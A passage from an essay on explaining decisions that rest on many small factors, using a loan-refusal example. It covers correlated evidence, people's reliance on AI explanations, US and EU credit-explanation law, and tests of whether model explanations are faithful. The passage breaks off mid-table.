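| To find faults in the model | The full list, for many cases | Any factor that people might object to, however small |

These purposes can conflict. Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactual explanations with lists of main reasons, such as those required by US credit law. A counterfactual tends to cite the facts that are easiest to change enough to reverse the decision. This helps an applicant who plans to reapply, but it may omit the facts that counted most heavily against them. A list of main reasons includes those facts but may omit the ones that are easiest to change. If the applicant's purpose isn't clear, the model can ask, or begin with a sentence that helps with any of these purposes, such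 as the count of thirty against ten.

### An older debate about many weak reasons

People debated whether to rely on many weak reasons well before they asked language models to explain their decisions. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 essay by Holden Karnofsky for the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts two styles of reasoning. Sequence thinking builds a single chain of steps and accepts whatever follows from it. Cluster thinking weighs the conclusions of several perspectives against each other, limiting the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

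In the essay's example, a donor compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker multiplies the tiny probability of success by an enormous number of future lives and chooses the space charity. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, but gives more weight to the vaccination charity's stronger organisation and the better record of charities like it.

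Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions but is harder to explain. The essay describes intelligent people who give a single unconvincing reason when asked why they believe something. Karnofsky suspects that they are weighing many considerations, can't list them all, and mention one of the weightier ones. Listeners then underestimate these people's judgment. If a model names only three of thirty equally important reasons, a loan officer who finds those three weak may make the same mistake and reject sound advice.

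The essay acknowledges an overlap with Jonah Sinick's contrast between many weak arguments and one relatively strong one. The case for using many weak arguments is that the conclusion depends less on any one of them. Six independent considerations that each double the odds turn even odds into 64 to 1. If one of them is worthless, the odds are still 32 to 1. Someone who relies on a single argument is back at even odds if it fails.

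Critics object that weak arguments are easy to produce for any side, so a long list may show only how hard someone looked. The arguments may also share a hidden cause. An investor might like a company because its industry is growing, colleagues are enthusiastic and talented people are joining, but a bubble would produce all three. Defenders of the approach recommend listing the arguments on both sides and asking opponents for theirs. A model's statement that "thirty facts counted against the application" is informative only if the model looked just as hard for facts in the applicant's favour and reports how many it found.

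A crux is a belief that would change your mind about a question if you gave it up. In a technique called double crux, two people who disagree look for one belief that would change both their minds. In 2017, a critic objected that most carefully considered beliefs have no crux, because they rest on many considerations of moderate strength. On this view, people who disagree should instead exchange their strongest considerations and start with those where discussion is most likely to change someone's confidence.

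People who taught the technique replied that their students found cruxes surprisingly often. The critic considered this weak evidence because the reports came from the teachers and from people who had chosen to attend, often at considerable cost. Another reply was that a person can combine many small pieces of evidence into one larger claim and treat that claim as the crux. Combining them is always possible, but the result is about as informative as telling the applicant that the refusal depended on the file as a whole.

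Many reasons can depend on one unstated assumption. You may have dozens of reasons to believe that a dropped ball will accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them are irrelevant if you are on the Moon. The facts in the loan file could also share an assumption. Suppose 21 of the 30 facts against the applicant, and none of the 10 in favour, come from one credit report. If that report belongs to someone else, removing it reverses the decision, although no single fact in it was decisive. A good explanation should therefore mention any source that many of the facts share.

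*Death by a Single Cut* disagrees with the critic of double crux and argues that a rational person should give only their strongest argument. For example, someone who has looked in a closet and seen no monkey should give that as their reason for believing there isn't one. They should leave out the fact that monkeys don't live in the area, because it adds little. This is good advice for the bankruptcy case, where one fact outweighs everything else.

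One reader replies with an example of a belief that has no crux. Two friends, Albert and Beth, each say that Albert has converted to Christianity. If one report turned out to be mistaken, the other would still leave the reader fairly confident. The reader argues that presenting such a belief as if it had a crux is dishonest and makes the belief harder for others to correct. Someone might spend an hour refuting the supposed crux and find that the belief hasn't changed, much like the applicant who waits two years to fix one entry.

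### An order of choices

In conversation, a model can work through these choices in order:

1. Establish what it knows about its weights. If it has only its own impression, it should say so, or run experiments first if it can.
2. If one fact decided the matter, name it first and say that the advice would be different without it.
3. If a few facts carry most of the weight, name them and give the share they leave out.
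4. If the decision is spread, say so before naming any facts, and give the balance on both sides. Any facts it then names should be clearly labelled as examples.
5. Mention anything that could undo many of the facts at once, such as a shared source.
6. Mention any factor the listener would probably object to, even if its weight was small.
7. Add what the listener's purpose requires, such as the size of change needed or the track record, and offer the full list.

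Often the first step will show that the model doesn't know its weights. It then can't honestly say that thirty facts counted equally, and it can't honestly say that three of them mattered most. It can still give reasons, as long as it says what kind of reasons they are:

> I recommend declining, but I can't tell how much each fact influenced me. The short employment history and high card balances are good reasons for caution, but they may not be what produced my advice. Running the file again without them would show whether they made a difference.

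The officer will rightly treat the two facts as arguments to check against the file, but may also take the admission as a sign that the advice is poor. The model's ability to judge loans is separate from its ability to explain its judgments, so if it has a track record, this is a good place to mention it.

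## Stating how sure the model is

A model that can't tell which facts influenced it may still have good grounds for confidence in its advice. It should state separately how likely the decision is to be right and how well it knows why it made the decision. Otherwise, readers will easily mistake doubt about the reasons for doubt about the advice.

### Sure of the advice, or sure of the reasons

Suppose the bank has tested the model on files like the first applicant's, and the advice proved right 95% of the time. Nobody has measured how much each fact weighs. The model can then be confident about its advice but not about its reasons:

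> I'm about 95% sure that declining is right, because my advice on similar files was right that often in a trial. I'm much less sure what led me to that advice. The short employment history and the card balances are my best guesses, and I haven't tested them.

Now take a file with 21 facts against the applicant and 19 in favour, each with a weight of 0.15. The total is only 0.3, a probability of 57.4%, but the model has rerun the file many times with different facts removed:

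> I think there is a 57% chance that declining is correct, which is close to even. I know fairly well how I got there, because I reran the file with facts removed and found that 21 counted against approval and 19 counted for it, all about equally.

Everyday hedges don't make clear whether a model is unsure of its advice or of the reason it gives. In "I think you should decline because of the short employment history", the words "I think" could apply to either or both. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) says the meaning of such phrases depends heavily on context, and cites evidence that models' hedges don't reliably match their internal confidence.

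A model can state its confidence in its advice as a percentage, because outcomes can show whether that percentage was accurate. For its reasons, it is more useful to say whether the model found them by experiment or by guessing. Readers should assume it guessed unless it ran an experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, and has no separate access to that process. A percentage can still work for a reason if the model attaches it to a prediction, such as "I'm 90% sure I would give the same advice without the employment history."

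An accurate account of the reasons doesn't make the 95% correct either. Removing facts shows how much each one changes the model's estimate, but not whether it should change it that much. When a decision rests on many facts, the model can report every weight exactly and still be badly overconfident.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The loan model reaches 95.3% by adding the effects of forty factors as if each were independent evidence. But a missed payment, a high card balance and low savings may all result from the same month of illness. Once the bank knows about one of them, the other two add less information than they would alone.

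Overlap between facts matters only when it occurs among applicants for whom the same decision is right. Most useful facts are correlated across all applicants because people who can't repay tend to look worse on many of them, and this correlation doesn't distort the sum.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is easy to calculate if all the factors are equally informative and every pair is equally correlated.

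Give each factor a score x, which is higher the more it favours declining. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance v. Their average is m if declining is right and −m if approving is right. Dividing the height of the first curve at x by the height of the second, and taking the logarithm, gives the weight of evidence from one factor:

2mx / v

If the n factors are independent, their weights add up. Writing S for the sum of all the scores, the log-odds are

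2mS / v

This is the model's sum, 3.0 in the loan example. Now let every pair of factors have correlation r. The average of S is still nm or −nm, but S varies more, because the factors' errors tend to go the same way. Each of the n factors contributes v to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rv:

variance of S = nv + n(n − 1)rv = nv[1 + (n − 1)r]

S is itself a normally distributed score, so the formula for one factor applies to it, with nm in place of m and this variance in place of v:

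log-odds = 2(nm)S / (nv[1 + (n − 1)r]) = (2mS / v) / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The sum of the factors contains all their evidence about which decision is right, because the differences between the factors follow the same pattern either way. The correct log-odds are therefore the model's sum divided by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of factors and r is the correlation between any two of them. With forty factors and r = 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so a sum of 3.0 gives correct log-odds of 1.02.

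| Correlation r | Divisor | Log-odds | Probability that declining is right | Equivalent number of independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 40 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 2.16 | 89.6% | 28.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 1.02 | 73.4% | 13.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.61 | 64.8% | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.34 | 58.4% | 4.5 |

A correlation of 0.05 is so weak that one factor accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in another. It does this much damage because forty factors form 780 pairs. Adding more facts helps less and less, since the equivalent number of independent factors can never exceed 1/r. As *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes, a correlation of 0.1 limits it to about ten, whether there are 100 observations or 1,000. (This number is different from the effective number of factors, which is 40 in every row.)

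Overlap between factors barely changes the model's confidence in refusing the second applicant. The bankruptcy is a single fact, so its weight stays at 3.5 if it is unrelated to the other factors. Only the five small factors in the applicant's favour overlap. At r = 0.05, their combined weight falls from 0.5 to 0.42, which raises the model's confidence slightly, to 95.6%.

In the first file, correcting for overlap lowers the model's confidence without changing its advice, but only because the model started from an even chance. The correction reduces the weight of the evidence and doesn't change the starting odds. If only one application in ten deserved refusal, the correction would lower the probability that declining is right from 69% to 23.5%, so the model should recommend approval.

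Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives the same discount and warns that it is exact only for equally correlated normal errors. It can be somewhat off for yes/no reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable. At a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula for normal errors gives 1.88.

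Weak correlation can greatly reduce the strength of evidence in other models too. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which the evidence multiplies the odds by 20.67 if the observations are independent, about as much as in the loan file. The multiplier falls to 13.78 at a correlation of 0.02 and to 2.21 at 0.30.

### Whether models notice overlap

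Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models make this correction. They gave four models thousands of invented cases, each with two sources and three reports per source, and told them exactly how strongly the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the evidence almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of one report as 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna gave all the reports too little weight. The two weaker models ran with reasoning off, which may explain part of the gap.

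Telling a model to count each source only once isn't a safe fix. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol still followed that instruction, which typically put their probabilities off by about 21 percentage points.

A loan file doesn't state how strongly its factors are correlated. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), models had to choose between conflicting reports without being given correlations. Whether the reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. A model may therefore be able to adjust for correlations it is given and still ignore overlapping evidence in an ordinary judgment.

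Careful reading can't always reveal the overlap either. Bara gives the example of two matching reports, each 70% reliable, whose wording is the same whether one was copied from the other or they are independent. The claim is 70% likely to be true if one is a copy and 84.5% likely if they are independent.

Bara also had a small language model estimate an invented company's revenue from a memo, up to 32 times per memo, and pooled the estimates as if independent. The 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32. A bank makes the same mistake if it runs its model 32 times on one file and counts the matching answers as confirmation. A second opinion from a different model helps less than it seems to, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially accurate models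 and those from the same developer.

### What to say about overlap

A model should name any source that many of the facts share, and also say whether its stated probability allows for the overlap. In one version of the first file, 21 of the 30 facts against the applicant come from one credit report. If those 21 have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and everything else is independent, their combined weight falls from 3.15 to 0.63. The other nine facts against the applicant add 1.35 and the ten in favour subtract 1.5, so the total is 0.48.

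> I recommend declining, with about 62% confidence. Thirty facts counted against the application and ten for it, but 21 of the thirty come from one credit report and tend to be wrong together. If I had counted them as separate evidence, my confidence would have been 95%.

Usually nobody knows the correlation, so the model can give a range, such as "between 58% and 95%, depending on how much these facts overlap", or at least say that it treated the facts as independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators into a probability of consciousness, states that it assumes independence, calls this assumption unrealistic, and warns that double counting may overstate the evidence. It compares the problem to reading two newspapers that rely on the same wire report, which is better evidence than reading one newspaper twice but worse than reading two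 independent stories.

The correction isn't always needed. If the 95% comes from a record of how similar cases turned out, that record already reflects any overlap. The correction is also unnecessary if the bank fitted all forty weights together to past outcomes, because a fact that adds little to the others then gets a small weight. In either case, dividing would make the model underconfident.

### How people respond to explanations and probabilities

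People can take an explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy did not improve (48.8%), but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

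In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues compared explanations written by a language model with a display of the AI's probability for each possible answer. Each group had 20 people, who solved ten hard problems, four of which the AI got wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles: followed correct AI answers | Visual puzzles: recovered from AI errors | Logic questions: followed correct AI answers | Logic questions: recovered from AI errors |
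|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases with explanations and 30 of 80 with probabilities. This is limited evidence for showing probabilities alone, because the difference across the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI systems. The probability display also covered every answer option, so it may have helped people find the right answer by showing them the AI's second choice, which is help that a loan officer who sees "95% decline" doesn't get.

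On the logic questions, which came from a law school admission test, people who saw explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities, a clearly significant difference. The difference in recovery from errors is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. One likely reason for the reversal from the visual puzzles is that the AI often gave very high probabilities on the logic questions even when it was wrong. On the visual puzzles, its probabilities were often spread over several answers, so people had some warning that it could be wrong.

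The experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the loan case. Its 320 participants used about a dozen facts per case to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. When GPT-4o's prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation, people followed it more often but were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, though less so when people noticed inconsistencies in the explanations.

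The length of an explanation may also affect whether people notice that an answer is wrong. In Friedman, Wang and colleagues' *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged whether a model's answers to critical thinking questions were correct. When the answer was wrong, the estimated chance of noticing was 54% for medium-length explanations, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. Only seven answers were wrong, so each length had just two or three questions, and some of these may have been harder than others.

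*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people adjusted how much they relied on a model to how confident it sounded, and reports that reliable verbal hedges can improve people's accuracy. The effect also depends on how much of the answer each hedge covers. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on small pieces of the text made people agree with the AI more often, while a single statement about the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. This is some reason to give the loan officer one overall probability instead of a confidence rating for each of forty facts.

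### The objection to stock hedges

If every answer carries a warning, people may stop reading the warnings, and the company can use them as an excuse when something goes wrong. The statement "many small factors contributed and none was decisive" could cause the same problems if a model attached it to every refusal, even when a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, decided the outcome.

The direct evidence that people ignore stock warnings is mixed. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice with and without disclaimers. Where the disclaimer appeared didn't significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them, and one respondent said a disclaimer increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limits. But the ratings are weak evidence, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 on a scale from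 1 to 5 even when there was no disclaimer. In an experiment cited by Marusich and colleagues, Bo and colleagues found that permanent disclaimers tended to help people rely on a model when they should.

A permanent warning can correct a reader's belief that the model is always right, but it doesn't show which answers to check. A warning that appears on every answer is equally common on right and wrong ones, so it adds ln 1, or 0, to the log-odds that any particular answer is wrong. If the model instead warns on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a warning triples the odds that the answer is wrong. A reader who would otherwise be 90% sure the answer is right should then be only 75% sure.

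A disclosure of uncertainty is informative about a case only if it varies with how likely the model is to be right. The very high probabilities on the logic questions failed this test because they often stayed high when the answer was wrong. If a model gives 73% for one file and 97% for another, the bank can later compare both numbers with what happened. That comparison can expose errors that a stock warning would hide, which also makes the numbers harder to use as an excuse.

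The same applies to statements about reasons. "I can't observe my own weights directly" is true of every decision the model makes, so it belongs in the documentation the bank gives its officers. The answer about an applicant should contain what is specific to that file, such as the 21 facts that came from one credit report.

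## When the law asks for the main reasons

The law limits how a bank can explain its refusal of a loan. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the rules treat each refusal as having a few main reasons. The European Union asks for an account of how the decision came about. Australian judges deal with a similar problem when they explain prison sentences, and their highest court has told them not to break a sentence down into numbers.

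### Principal reasons in US credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. In its official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says lenders must disclose the "principal reasons". It sets no fixed number, but says that giving more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

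The lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It must name a factor even if the connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of a car. It doesn't have to say how or why the factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

This works well for the second applicant. If a lender refuses someone automatically because of a bankruptcy, it must say so, and the applicant learns the one fact worth contesting. The lender can't just cite "many factors", because under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is insufficient to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

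For the first applicant, the two parts of the commentary are hard to follow together. Thirty facts counted equally against the application, so either all thirty are principal reasons or none is. A lender could list all thirty, since the number four is only advice, but one that follows the advice has to leave out 26 reasons as important as the four it lists.

### How lenders choose reason codes

Lenders usually pick their reasons from a set of standard phrases known as reason codes. The CFPB describes two ways to choose them from a scoring model. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

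In the first loan file, let a fact score 0.15 if it favours approval and −0.15 if it counts against. If a share q of the comparison group has that fact in its favour, the group's average score is

0.15q − 0.15(1 − q) = 0.30q − 0.15

The applicant scored −0.15, so the shortfall is 0.30q. Because the weights are equal, only q determines the ranking. The method therefore picks the facts on which other applicants most often do well, but these did not necessarily contribute more to the refusal than the others.

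If q is one half for every fact, all thirty shortfalls are 0.15 and the bank has to break a thirty-way tie. There are 27,405 possible lists of four, and 23,751 of them omit the applicant's postcode.

Small differences in q would break the tie, but the two methods can then rank the factors differently. Suppose 62% of the applicants who barely passed have a long employment history and 58% have low card balances. The shortfalls are 0.186 and 0.174, so employment ranks higher. If the figures for all applicants are 64% and 71%, the shortfalls are 0.192 and 0.213, so card balances rank higher. Both rankings comply with the rule. Using Shapley values instead adds another source of variation, since methods for attributing a score to individual factors often disagree.

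Whichever four the bank names, correcting all of them in the applicant's favour would still leave the model 85.8% sure that declining is right.

An applicant may also receive a second list, which explains their credit score. When a lender relies on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB warns that this list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal.

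The US rule rightly requires reasons to be specific and to come from the system that made the decision. It doesn't require lenders to say that many other facts counted just as much, which is what the first applicant most needs to know. But nothing in the commentary stops a lender from saying so.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The duty to give reasons is still in place, but the CFPB has withdrawn guidance on how it applies to AI. The CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders had to give reasons for credit decisions even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. It said in a second circular (2023) that lenders using AI couldn't tick reasons on a sample form if those reasons didn't accurately describe the decision.

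The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), though the National Consumer Law Center explains how lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court (NCLC 2025). The withdrawal removed the agency's explanation of how the rule applies to AI, but the commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors considered. A lender therefore still takes a legal risk if it sends a stock reason that its model didn't use.

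In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The first removed the provisions supporting liability for disparate impact, which means disproportionately harming a protected group without intending to. The second narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and the third restricted special credit programmes run for profit.

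A postcode can stand in for race, but its small weight keeps it off most lists of four reasons. Now that the disparate-impact provisions are gone from the regulation, lenders have less legal reason to look for small effects of this kind, and the notices won't show them either.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing.

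An Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand the score. A second court, asked to enforce that decision, appointed an expert. The expert thought the woman should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores it had produced with the same rule over one year, so that the woman could check the answer. The second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

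In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough by itself. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

The judges also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the first applicant, this counterfactual explanation would be that eleven facts would have had to be different. It suits a decision that rests on many weak factors much better than a list of four reasons does.

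The case is also a reason to be careful with the phrase "equal weighting". An honest description of the first loan refusal would include a very similar phrase, but the applicant couldn't learn from that alone which facts the bank used or whether each counted for or against the loan. In the Austrian case, the result obtained by equal weighting apparently didn't even match the assessment behind the refusal, and the CJEU said the company would have to explain the difference.

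A company that wants to withhold its weights as a trade secret must give them to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. That may include some decisions that a loan officer formally makes. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rules could still change. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

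### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right that clearly covers decisions people make with an AI system's help. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone significantly affected by such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to the National Law Review, that list includes credit assessment.

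Article 86 formally applies now but has little practical effect yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. In July, however, the European Union had postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, without postponing Article 86. According to a Council of the EU working paper on the earlier proposal, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Applicants will therefore have to wait until December 2027 to use the right.

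Under the amended Act, the rules for high-risk systems apply to systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that keeps using an older credit model unchanged may therefore not have to explain its decisions to applicants under Article 86, though the GDPR could still apply.

The phrase "main elements" could cause the same problem as "principal reasons" if banks read it as a request for a few important facts. The main elements of the first refusal are the number of facts on each side and their roughly equal weight. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A list of four facts would not enable the first applicant to do this, because they could disprove all four and still be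 refused.

### Sentencing by instinctive synthesis

A judge who sentences an offender may have to weigh the harm done, the offender's record, a guilty plea, remorse, age, prospects of reform and much else. Australian courts call their method *instinctive synthesis*, a phrase from a 1975 judgment in the state of Victoria. The judge considers everything together and decides on one sentence.

Australia's highest court, the High Court, endorsed the method in *Wong v The Queen* (2001). A lower court had issued a guideline that tied sentences for drug importers largely to the weight of the drug. Three High Court judges reasoned that giving a number to some considerations distorts the balance among all the others. In *Markarian v The Queen* (2005), the majority confirmed that judges may not reach a sentence by adding and subtracting item by item from a starting figure. In a separate judgment, Justice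 McHugh described the accepted method, in which the judge identifies the relevant factors, discusses their significance, and only then decides on the sentence.

Critics say this way of sentencing hides the judge's reasoning. Justice Kirby objected to the language of instinct in *Markarian*, and the legal scholar Mirko Bagaric called in 2015 for courts to abandon the method. An offender may learn that an earlier conviction counted, but not whether it added a month or three years. That makes it hard to show that the judge gave the conviction too much weight, or to predict what the next judge will do.

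The judges in *Wong* answered that the phrase describes balancing many conflicting considerations in a single result, and wasn't meant to make sentencing mysterious. The *Markarian* majority added that the law strongly favours transparency, because victims, the parties, appeal courts and the public all need reasoning they can follow. They accepted that some arithmetic may help in a simple case, with only one or a few important matters to weigh, but thought the case before them involved too many considerations. This distinction is close to the one between concentrated and spread decisions. Appeal courts also check the outcome, and can overturn a plainly unjust sentence even if they find no specific mistake in the reasons.

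The doctrine is right that a decision based on many factors needs an explanation that covers the factors on both sides. It is also right to discourage invented numbers.

The objection to giving numbers is much weaker when someone has measured them. A bank can reassess the same loan file a thousand times with facts removed at random, whereas a judge can't resentence the same offender that way to measure the effect of remorse. If the bank finds that each fact has a weight of about 0.15, it has no reason to withhold that from the applicant, except perhaps to protect a trade secret.

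### Babic and Cohen's objection

All these rules assume that the institution can find out why it made its decision. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen dispute this for opaque AI models in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They mainly criticize explaining a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. The simpler model gives reasons that people can follow, but it didn't make the decision. People are promised the actual reasons but get a story constructed afterwards, which Babic and Cohen call insincere by design.

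Babic and Cohen argue that such explanations often lack the benefits that would justify requiring them by law. They don't reveal the actual reasons, they are a poor guide to what a person should do next, and they can't support judgments such as blame. A legislature that requires them may therefore give people false reassurance. Babic and Cohen would rather have institutions choose openly between using a model that people can understand directly, though it may be less accurate, and accepting an opaque one without pretending to explain it.

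One reply is that a bank can explain a decision afterwards by testing its own model instead of a substitute. It can remove facts from the file and run the file through the model again, however opaque the network is.

Babic and Cohen could object that these experiments show which facts mattered but not how the model used them, and that a file with facts removed may be unlike any the model normally processes. Both objections are fair, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal mostly needs to know which facts mattered and how much, and the experiments address that.

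Their preferred remedy, replacing an opaque model with one people can understand, ensures that the reasons are real but not that a short list represents them fairly. The loan model in this example adds up forty equally weighted factors, which is about as easy to understand as a model can be, yet a bank using it could still send four true reasons and mislead the applicant. The bank could solve both problems by using a rule with only a few factors, though that rule may predict less well.

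### A notice for the first applicant

A bank could combine the better parts of these approaches:

> We declined your application. We weighed forty facts about equally. Thirty counted against you and ten in your favour. The thirty include your length of employment, card balances, a recent missed payment and time at your address. Correcting these four would not have changed the result, because at least eleven of the thirty would have had to be in your favour. We have attached the full list.

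The attached list includes the postcode and the other 25 facts against the applicant, so it leaves out no possible principal reason. The four examples keep the notice readable, and the sentence about eleven facts gives the kind of information the CJEU suggested. No regulator has approved this wording, and a lender would still need to check it against local law.

The applicant also can't check whether the notice is true. A bank could send nearly the same notice to the applicant with the bankruptcy, who would have no way to tell that it was false. The Austrian court raised this concern when it asked whether people must be able to verify what a company tells them, since a right to information would be worth little if companies could give incorrect information unnoticed.

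## Testing whether an explanation is honest

An applicant can't check the bank's notice, but an auditor with query access to the model can. The auditor changes the file, runs the model again, and compares the result with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. Most published tests change one thing at a time, which works for the bankruptcy file but not for the file with forty small facts.

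### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the Counterfactual Test in 2023. It inserts a word into a question. If the model's answer changes, the test checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Siegel and colleagues ran this test and three others on 75 models from 13 families.

In one example, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether this supports or contradicts the claim that she wants her class to enjoy the trip, and it was certain that the text did neither. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model put the probability of a contradiction at 97.2%. Its explanation mentioned "exultantly", so it passed the test. In another example, adding "greyish" before "building" moved the same model from a 99.8% probability that a claim was undecided to a 93.8%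 probability that it was true. That explanation failed because it never mentioned "greyish".

The score is a simple fraction:

CT = (insertions that changed the answer and appear in the explanation) / (insertions that changed the answer)

The formula ignores insertions that did not change the model's answer, so a model loses no marks for mentioning them. A model can therefore pass this test by repeating its whole input. Siegel and colleagues prove this with an imaginary model that answers at random and then copies out the question. The copy contains every inserted word, so the model scores 100%.

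An earlier paper by Siegel and others, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), introduced a correlational version, the CCT. For each insertion, let E be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. Let I be the shift in the model's probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across all possible answers. Then

CCT = correlation between E and I

Copying the input into the explanation no longer helps, because E is then always 1 and can't vary with I. To score well, a model has to mention influential words more often than words that had no effect on its decision.

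Companies don't always reveal their models' probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues also propose the phi-CCT. It replaces I with a simpler measure that is 1 if the model's top answer changed and 0 if it didn't. This loses some information, because a shift from 49% to 51% counts as a change but one from 1% to 49% does not. Such cases were rare in their experiments, where the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT. The original CT accounted for only 9%.

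All of these tests check whether an explanation contains the inserted word or another form of it. They therefore give no credit for a synonym, but give full credit to an explanation that calls the word irrelevant.

### Brief and full explanations

The two correlations tend to favour short explanations, because most random insertions change nothing. On one set of common-sense questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Mentioning irrelevant words therefore lowers a model's score far more than leaving out influential ones.

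Call the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention the hit rate (this equals the CT), and the share of the other insertions that they mention the false-alarm rate. Let k be the number of insertions that changed the answer divided by the number that didn't. Siegel and colleagues show that

phi-CCT = √k × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / √[(k × hit rate + false-alarm rate) × (k × (1 − hit rate) + 1 − false-alarm rate)]

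The next table applies this to an invented model that can explain itself briefly or fully.

| Explanation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | phi-CCT if 50% of insertions change the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
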